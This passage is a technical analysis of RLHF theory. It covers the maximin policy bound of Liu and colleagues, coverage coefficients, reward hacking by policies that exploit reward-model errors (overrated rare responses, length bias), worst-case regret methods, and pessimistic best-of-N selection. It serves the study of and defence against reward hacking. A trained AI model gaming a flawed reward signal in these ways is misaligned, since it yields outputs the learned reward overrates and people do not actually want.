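### The bound on the shortfall

Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues compares the maximin policy π̂ with any target policy π_t. Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward. The theorem assumes that r* is in the class, that all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that 𝒩 is finite for ε = 1/(6(1 + e^R_max)N). It sets

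η = √(24Λ/N) / (1 + e^R_max)² and β = 1/√N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall J(π_t) − J(π̂) is then at most

[ (√6/4) · (1 + e^R_max)² · (C² + 1) · √Λ + E_x[KL(π_t ‖ π_ref)] ] / √N.

C is the coverage coefficient, which Liu and colleagues adapt from Zhan and colleagues. For a candidate reward r, the error on a pair of responses is the true reward difference between them minus the difference under r. Each candidate has a ratio, which is its average error over pairs with one response from π_t and one from the baseline policy, divided by its root-mean-square error over pairs in the data distribution. C is the largest such ratio over all rewards in the class, or zero if none is positive.

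In the example with A, B and C, suppose the baseline always answers A. If the target also always answers A, every error cancels and C = 0. If the target always answers B, the data constrain the relevant error almost perfectly and C is about 1. If it always answers C, only one comparison in 1,001 gives information about the error, and C is √1001, or about 32. The theorem is useless for that last target, but a developer who wants to match the best policy, which always answers A, only needs the data to cover that policy.

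For linear rewards, C has a simple upper bound. Let m be the difference between the average features of the target's responses and those of the baseline's, and let Σ be the average over the data of (h¹ − h⁰)(h¹ − h⁰)ᵀ, where h¹ and h⁰ are the feature vectors of the two responses in a comparison. If Σ is invertible,

C ≤ √( mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m ).

A developer can estimate this from samples without knowing r*.

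For a general class, Liu and colleagues bound C by the largest ratio between the probability of a pair under the two policies and its probability in the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square root of this ratio is also an upper bound. Both bounds are too large to be useful for text. If the target doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token response, the ratio for that response alone is 2¹⁰⁰. A useful value of C for a language model therefore has to come from the structure of the reward class, which lets comparisons of some responses constrain the rewards of others.

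If the two responses in each comparison are independent samples from the same model, using the preferred responses as the baseline contributes a factor of at most 2 to the ratio. This is because a response can be the preferred one at most twice as often as the model produces it.

### Proof in three terms

Let V(π) = E_π[r*] − E_base[r*] − β · E_x[KL(π ‖ π_ref)]. The shortfall J(π_t) − J(π̂) is the sum of three terms:

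- V(π_t) − G(π̂)/η
- G(π̂)/η − V(π̂)
- β · E_x[ KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ]

Because π̂ has the best worst-case score, G(π̂) ≥ G(π_t). Replacing G(π̂) with G(π_t) therefore bounds the first term above by the largest value of D_r − L_D(r)/η over rewards r in the class, where D_r is the average error of r on pairs from the target and the baseline.

The second term is at most L_D(r*)/η, by the lower bound above. This is the step that requires r* to be in the class. The third term is at most β · E_x[KL(π_t ‖ π_ref)], because a KL divergence is never negative.

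Adding these together, the shortfall is at most

max_r { D_r + ( L_D(r*) − L_D(r) ) / η } + β · E_x[KL(π_t ‖ π_ref)].

A reward can have a large D_r only by misjudging the target's responses. If the data cover those responses, such a reward also fits the comparisons poorly, and its loss cancels the gain. Let Δ_r be the root-mean-square error of r on the data distribution. By the definition of coverage, D_r ≤ C · Δ_r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the proof also gives

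L_D(r*) − L_D(r) ≤ −2κ² · Δ_r² + 3Λ/N for every r in the class,

where κ is a lower bound on the slope of σ for reward differences between −R_max and R_max. The expression C · Δ_r − 2κ² · Δ_r²/η is at most C²η/(8κ²), whatever Δ_r is. The shortfall is therefore at most

C²η/(8κ²) + 3Λ/(ηN) + β · E_x[KL(π_t ‖ π_ref)].

A larger η increases the first part and reduces the second. The theorem's η balances them when C = 1. (The printed proof leaves a factor of κ out of η, but the theorem includes it.)

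This argument does not require the class to be convex or convex-like. Only Corollary 5.7 uses those conditions, to extend the bound to the policy that RPO aims at. For a non-convex class, the bound still holds for a policy found by solving the maximin problem directly.

### What the constants amount to

With C = 1, Λ = 9 and N = 60,000, and without the KL part, the published bound is 0.21 when R_max = 1. When R_max = 5, the bound is 335, although no policy can then fall short by more than 5.

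Most of this growth comes from a loose estimate of κ. Liu and colleagues use 1/(1 + e^R_max)², but the smallest slope of σ on the interval is e^R_max/(1 + e^R_max)², which is 148 times larger for R_max = 5. The proof also assumes that the squared Hellinger distance between two sets of choice probabilities is at least the squared total variation distance, but the paper's definition, with its factor of ½, guarantees only half of that. For two coins that land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.6, the squared total variation distance is 0.01 and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.005. Correcting this doubles the part of the bound that contains C². The table applies both corrections and adjusts η to the new κ.

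| R_max | Published bound | Corrected bound | Corrected bound as share of R_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 3 | 6.7 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 5 | 335 | 3.4 | 68% |

The corrected bound still gets worse for large rewards because choices carry little information about large gaps in reward. An annotator picks the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so it takes many comparisons to tell these gaps apart.

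The KL part is smaller in this example. A target with a divergence of 30 from the reference policy adds 30/√60,000, or 0.12. A target that always gives one particular long response may have a divergence in the hundreds. Rashidinejad and Tian replace this part with one that does not depend on the reference policy. With inverse-length weights, the weighted entropy in POWER is at most the logarithm of the product of the vocabulary size and the maximum response length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, this bound is 18.4, which adds about 0.075, up to a constant factor.

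Liu and colleagues extend the bound to deployment prompts that differ in frequency from the training prompts, when the target is the best policy for every prompt. They multiply the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's deployment frequency to its training frequency. If coding prompts make up 1% of training and half of deployment, the factor is at least 50. To support their assumption about this ratio, they plotted the first two principal components of 1,536-dimensional prompt embeddings and found that the training and benchmark prompts overlapped. This is weak evidence, because the prompts may still differ in the other dimensions.

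### The cost of a large reward class

Λ = 9 describes a very small class. With δ = 0.05, it corresponds to a list of about 400 candidate rewards.

If rewards are linear, with feature vectors of length at most 1, weight vectors of length at most ½ and a constant of ½ added to keep rewards between 0 and 1, each feature adds about 14 to Λ at the theorem's ε. Ten features raise the corrected bound from 0.11 to 0.46. With 4,096 features, a plausible size for the last layer of a language model, the bound is about 9, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.11 again would take more than 600 million comparisons, even with C still at 1.

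The class of all Lipschitz rewards is much larger. To approximate such a reward within ε in d dimensions, we can divide the space into cubes with sides proportional to ε and give an approximate reward for each. There are about (1/ε)^d cubes, so Λ grows at this rate. The theorem's ε is proportional to 1/N, so Λ grows like N^d and the bound like N^((d−1)/2). The bound stays constant for d = 1 and grows with more data for larger d.

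A coarser cover improves this. Keeping ε free adds an error proportional to ε/η to the bound, which then has the form

η + ( ε + ε^(−d)/N ) / η,

apart from constants. The best choices are ε = N^(−1/(d+1)) and η = √ε, so the bound shrinks like N^(−1/(2(d+1))). For d = 10, halving it takes 2²² times as much data, or about four million times. For a fixed linear class it takes about four times as much. A sharper proof might help, but no method can estimate an arbitrary Lipschitz function with an average error that shrinks faster than about N^(−1/(d+2)). Even at that rate, halving the error for d = 10 takes 4,096 times as much data.

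The Lipschitz class is convex and compact, so it meets every condition for exchanging the order of play, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to use in more than a few dimensions. A finite list of reward models has a small Λ but is not convex. Letting the opponent randomise over the list gives a convex set without changing the maximin policy, so the bound for K models still uses Λ = log(K/δ), but the guarantee holds only if one of the K models is the true reward.

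Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that developers cannot compute bounds of this type for a class of unknown complexity, and that the coverage coefficient depends on the unknown true reward. They instead bound the error in the reward model's parameters, using quantities calculated from the data and the trained model.

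The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the gradients of the reward differences to be above zero. The matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each comparison, so its smallest eigenvalue is always zero when the reward model has more parameters than there are comparisons. The result could apply when developers train a few thousand parameters on tens of thousands of comparisons, but not when they train a whole network with billions of parameters. The theorem also assumes that some parameter setting gives the true reward.

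### When the true reward is outside the class

If the class does not contain r* but contains a reward within e of it at every input, we can use that reward in place of r* in the second term of the proof. The bound on the shortfall then grows by 2e plus 1/η times that reward's extra loss. Averaged over datasets, the extra loss is at most e²/2. With η = 0.005, an error of e = 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the bound, while e = 0.1 adds about 1.2. Small errors are therefore tolerable, but moderate ones can make the guarantee worthless because the extra loss is divided by η.

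An error that all the candidates share is harder to handle. If every reward in the class rises with response length and the true reward doesn't, a policy can raise its worst-case score by writing longer responses. More comparisons will not correct this error, and it will not show up as disagreement between the candidates. A developer can add rewards that ignore length, but as Chen and colleagues point out, keeping the class small enough for a bound makes it more likely to exclude the true reward.

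Realisability also requires the annotators to share one reward, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. If two groups have opposite preferences, the fitted reward may describe neither group.

### Small average error and large regret

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all the data and still lead to a poor policy. Suppose that a reference policy gives ordinary responses 99.9% of the time, and that their true and learned rewards are both 0.5. The other 0.1% of the time, it gives a bad response with true reward 0 and learned reward 1. The average error of the learned reward is only 0.001. But the policy that maximises the learned reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β = 0.05 gives the bad response 96% of the time, and the average true reward falls from about 0.5 to 0.02.

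A result that Wang and colleagues use to set their method's level of caution shows when a small error is harmless. Let h be the absolute error of the learned reward. For any λ > 0, the average of h under a policy π is at most

(1/λ) · [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λh)] ].

In the example, with the best λ, a policy's average error is at most 0.04 at a divergence of 0.1 and at most 0.22 at a divergence of 1. A policy that always gives the bad response has a divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, policies reached their best gold reward at divergences between 27 and 45. At divergences that large, a low average error under the reference policy gives no useful bound on the policy's error in this example.

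The maximin bound does not require a small divergence. Because the data cover the ordinary responses well, the maximin policy must do nearly as well as those responses once there are enough comparisons, however highly the learned reward rates the rare response.

### Good responses with few comparisons

Caution can also suppress good responses. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two ways sampling noise causes reward hacking. In Type I, as when C beat A, a bad response with few comparisons looks good by chance. In Type II, a good response with few comparisons looks bad by chance, and training moves a good initial model away from it.

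They prove that both happen in problems with three responses, where a policy is a softmax over scores between 0 and 1. In the Type I problem, at every sample size above one, DPO and SimPO have at least a 1/(e(1 + e)) chance, or about 10%, of falling more than 0.15 short of the best policy in the class. This bound matches the 27% chance that the annotator mislabels the rare response multiplied by 1/e, which is roughly the chance that the response appears exactly once when one appearance is expected. POWER finds the best policy in this problem if η is above (2 + e)/(N − 2 − e), which is about 0.0047 when N, the number of comparisons, is 1,000.

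In the Type II problem, the initial model is already the best policy in the class. DPO with an imitation term, which is the form of RPO's loss, makes it worse by more than 0.1 with the same minimum probability, whatever the weight on imitation. POWER ends up more than 0.2 below the initial model for every β and η.

This doesn't contradict the guarantees for RPO and POWER, which compare the trained policy only with policies that the data cover. If the initial model's most likely response appears in one comparison out of N, C² for the initial model is roughly N. The bound then grows like √N, so we can't use it to tell whether training has made the model worse.

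Rashidinejad and Tian respond with dynamic labels. For each pair of responses, they calculate the label at which the training gradient would be zero, given the model's current preference between the two. After each update they move the actual label a fraction γ of the way towards that value, so the label and the model's preference move towards each other. In the continuous-time version of these updates, the total change in the model's reward gap is proportional to the pair's share of the data, divided by γ. A rare pair therefore barely changes the model, while a common one moves it to the observed preference before the label has changed much.

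Their theorem guarantees that the model's preference changes by at most a chosen tolerance for rare pairs, whose share of the data is below a threshold μ_l. For common pairs, whose share is above a higher threshold μ_h, the preference converges to the frequency in the data. μ_h must be at least (2.57 / tolerance) × μ_l, so with a tolerance of 0.05, common pairs must be at least 51 times as frequent as rare ones. The theorem gives no guarantee for pairs between the two thresholds.

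Dynamic labels rely on the initial model wherever data are scarce, whereas the worst-case reward penalizes anything the data do not support. Which is better depends on whether the initial model or the dataset is more reliable, and the comparisons alone cannot establish that. Rashidinejad and Tian let the developer set the balance through η and γ. Combining dynamic labels with POWER gives POWER-DL, which scored highest in the earlier AlpacaEval comparison.

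Using the initial model's responses as RPO's baseline would help preserve them, but the guarantee would then require the comparisons to cover the initial model, which they don't in the Type II problem.

### Minimising worst-case regret

Worst-case training can also be too cautious in general, partly because the strength of the caution may depend on a parameter that the developer chose for another purpose. The rule that Hahami and colleagues recommend penalizes a response by its reward variance divided by 2β. For a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 1.25 at β = 0.1 and 12.5 at β = 0.01. A developer who lowers β to let the policy move further therefore also penalizes uncertain responses much more heavily.

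Wang and colleagues argue that the objective itself is at fault. A policy with a low worst-case reward may still be a good choice if every other policy would do badly under the same reward. They therefore minimise worst-case regret:

min_π max_r { max_π′ E_π′[r] − E_π[r] }.

Regret needs no baseline, because adding a constant to every reward cancels out.

For each prompt, they allow every reward whose absolute differences from the learned reward r̂ add up to at most δ, which here is a budget for errors, not a probability. The worst-case regret of a policy that gives response i with probability π_i is then

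δ + max_i ( r̂_i − δ · π_i ) − Σ π_i · r̂_i.

The corresponding worst-case value is Σ π_i · r̂_i − δ · max_i π_i. Its penalty depends only on the largest probability, not on which response has it.

Wang and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret does at least as well as maximising worst-case value whenever the learned reward ranks all responses correctly. It can do worse when the ranking is wrong. Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0.6, and δ = 1. Maximising worst-case value gives an even mixture, while minimising worst-case regret gives the first response 70% of the time. If the learned rewards are correct, the even mixture earns 0.80 and the 70–30 mixture earns 0.88. If the true rewards are the other way round, which this δ allows, the even mixture still earns 0.80 but the 70–30 mixture earns 0.72.

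The order of play can be exchanged for φ but not for regret. If the opponent chooses the reward first, the policy player picks the best policy for it, so regret is always zero. If the policy player moves first, its best policy in the example is the 70–30 mixture, which has a worst-case regret of 0.42. The obstacle is that the opponent maximises regret, which is convex in the reward, and a convex reward class doesn't change this. Wang and colleagues avoid the exchange by solving the opponent's problem with the formula above, then adding a bonus to the reward of sampled responses during training.

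Their guarantees still assume that the true reward is in the set. They bound the shortfall of the worst-case-value policy using the largest ratio of the best policy's response probabilities to those in a coverage distribution. For the regret policy, they replace the best policy's probabilities with the differences between its probabilities and those of other plausible policies, so any probability the policies share cancels. If the policies share little probability, though, the regret policy's bound can be larger. The coverage coefficient in Liu and colleagues' theorem already cancels shared probability in a similar way, but only probability shared with the baseline.

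The experiments used a policy with half a billion parameters, and the results were averaged over five training runs. The learned reward agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. GRPO, the training algorithm that the method modifies, reached a peak gold reward of 1.27, compared with 1.43 for the full method. A simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, reached 1.17. The gain over GRPO thus depends on spreading the bonus over several responses and on increasing δ as the policy moves away from its starting point.

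Excess caution may not fully explain the poor result of worst-case optimisation described earlier. At their best points, that method and the full regret method had moved about equally far (divergences of 33 and 32) and had similar learned rewards (2.55 and 2.53), but they differed in how much of that reward reflected real improvement. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune the other settings. A developer without an evaluator more reliable than the learned reward model is likely to see a smaller gain.

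### Pessimism in best-of-N selection

Developers can apply caution when selecting responses, without retraining the policy. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N gives more chances of finding a good response, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates. A response with a probability of 0.1% appears among 10 samples 1% of the time and among 512 samples 40% of the time.

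*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the reward for unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the language model. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model, using answer correctness as the true reward. They trained the predictor only on responses to school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard has reasoning tasks from other domains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

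| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, the best results came from ignoring the reward and picking the response with the smallest prediction error. The penalty therefore helps partly by selecting typical responses, regardless of their reward. This works when the language model's typical answer is often right, but it would also reject correct but unusual answers, which is the Type II problem again.

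The choice of features mattered. Yu and colleagues also trained the predictor on the outputs of a random network, a standard way to detect novelty in reinforcement learning. When the penalty made up 80% of the combined score, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 74.9% with random features and 81.0% with the reward model's own features. Accuracy with the reward alone was 71.2%.

Unlike G(π), the penalised score is not a proven lower bound on the true reward. Prediction error measures how unfamiliar a response is, but a reward model can also be wrong about familiar ones. For a simplified setting with linear rewards, Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised score's advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(log N), under conditions on the features and the predictor that they describe as somewhat strong.
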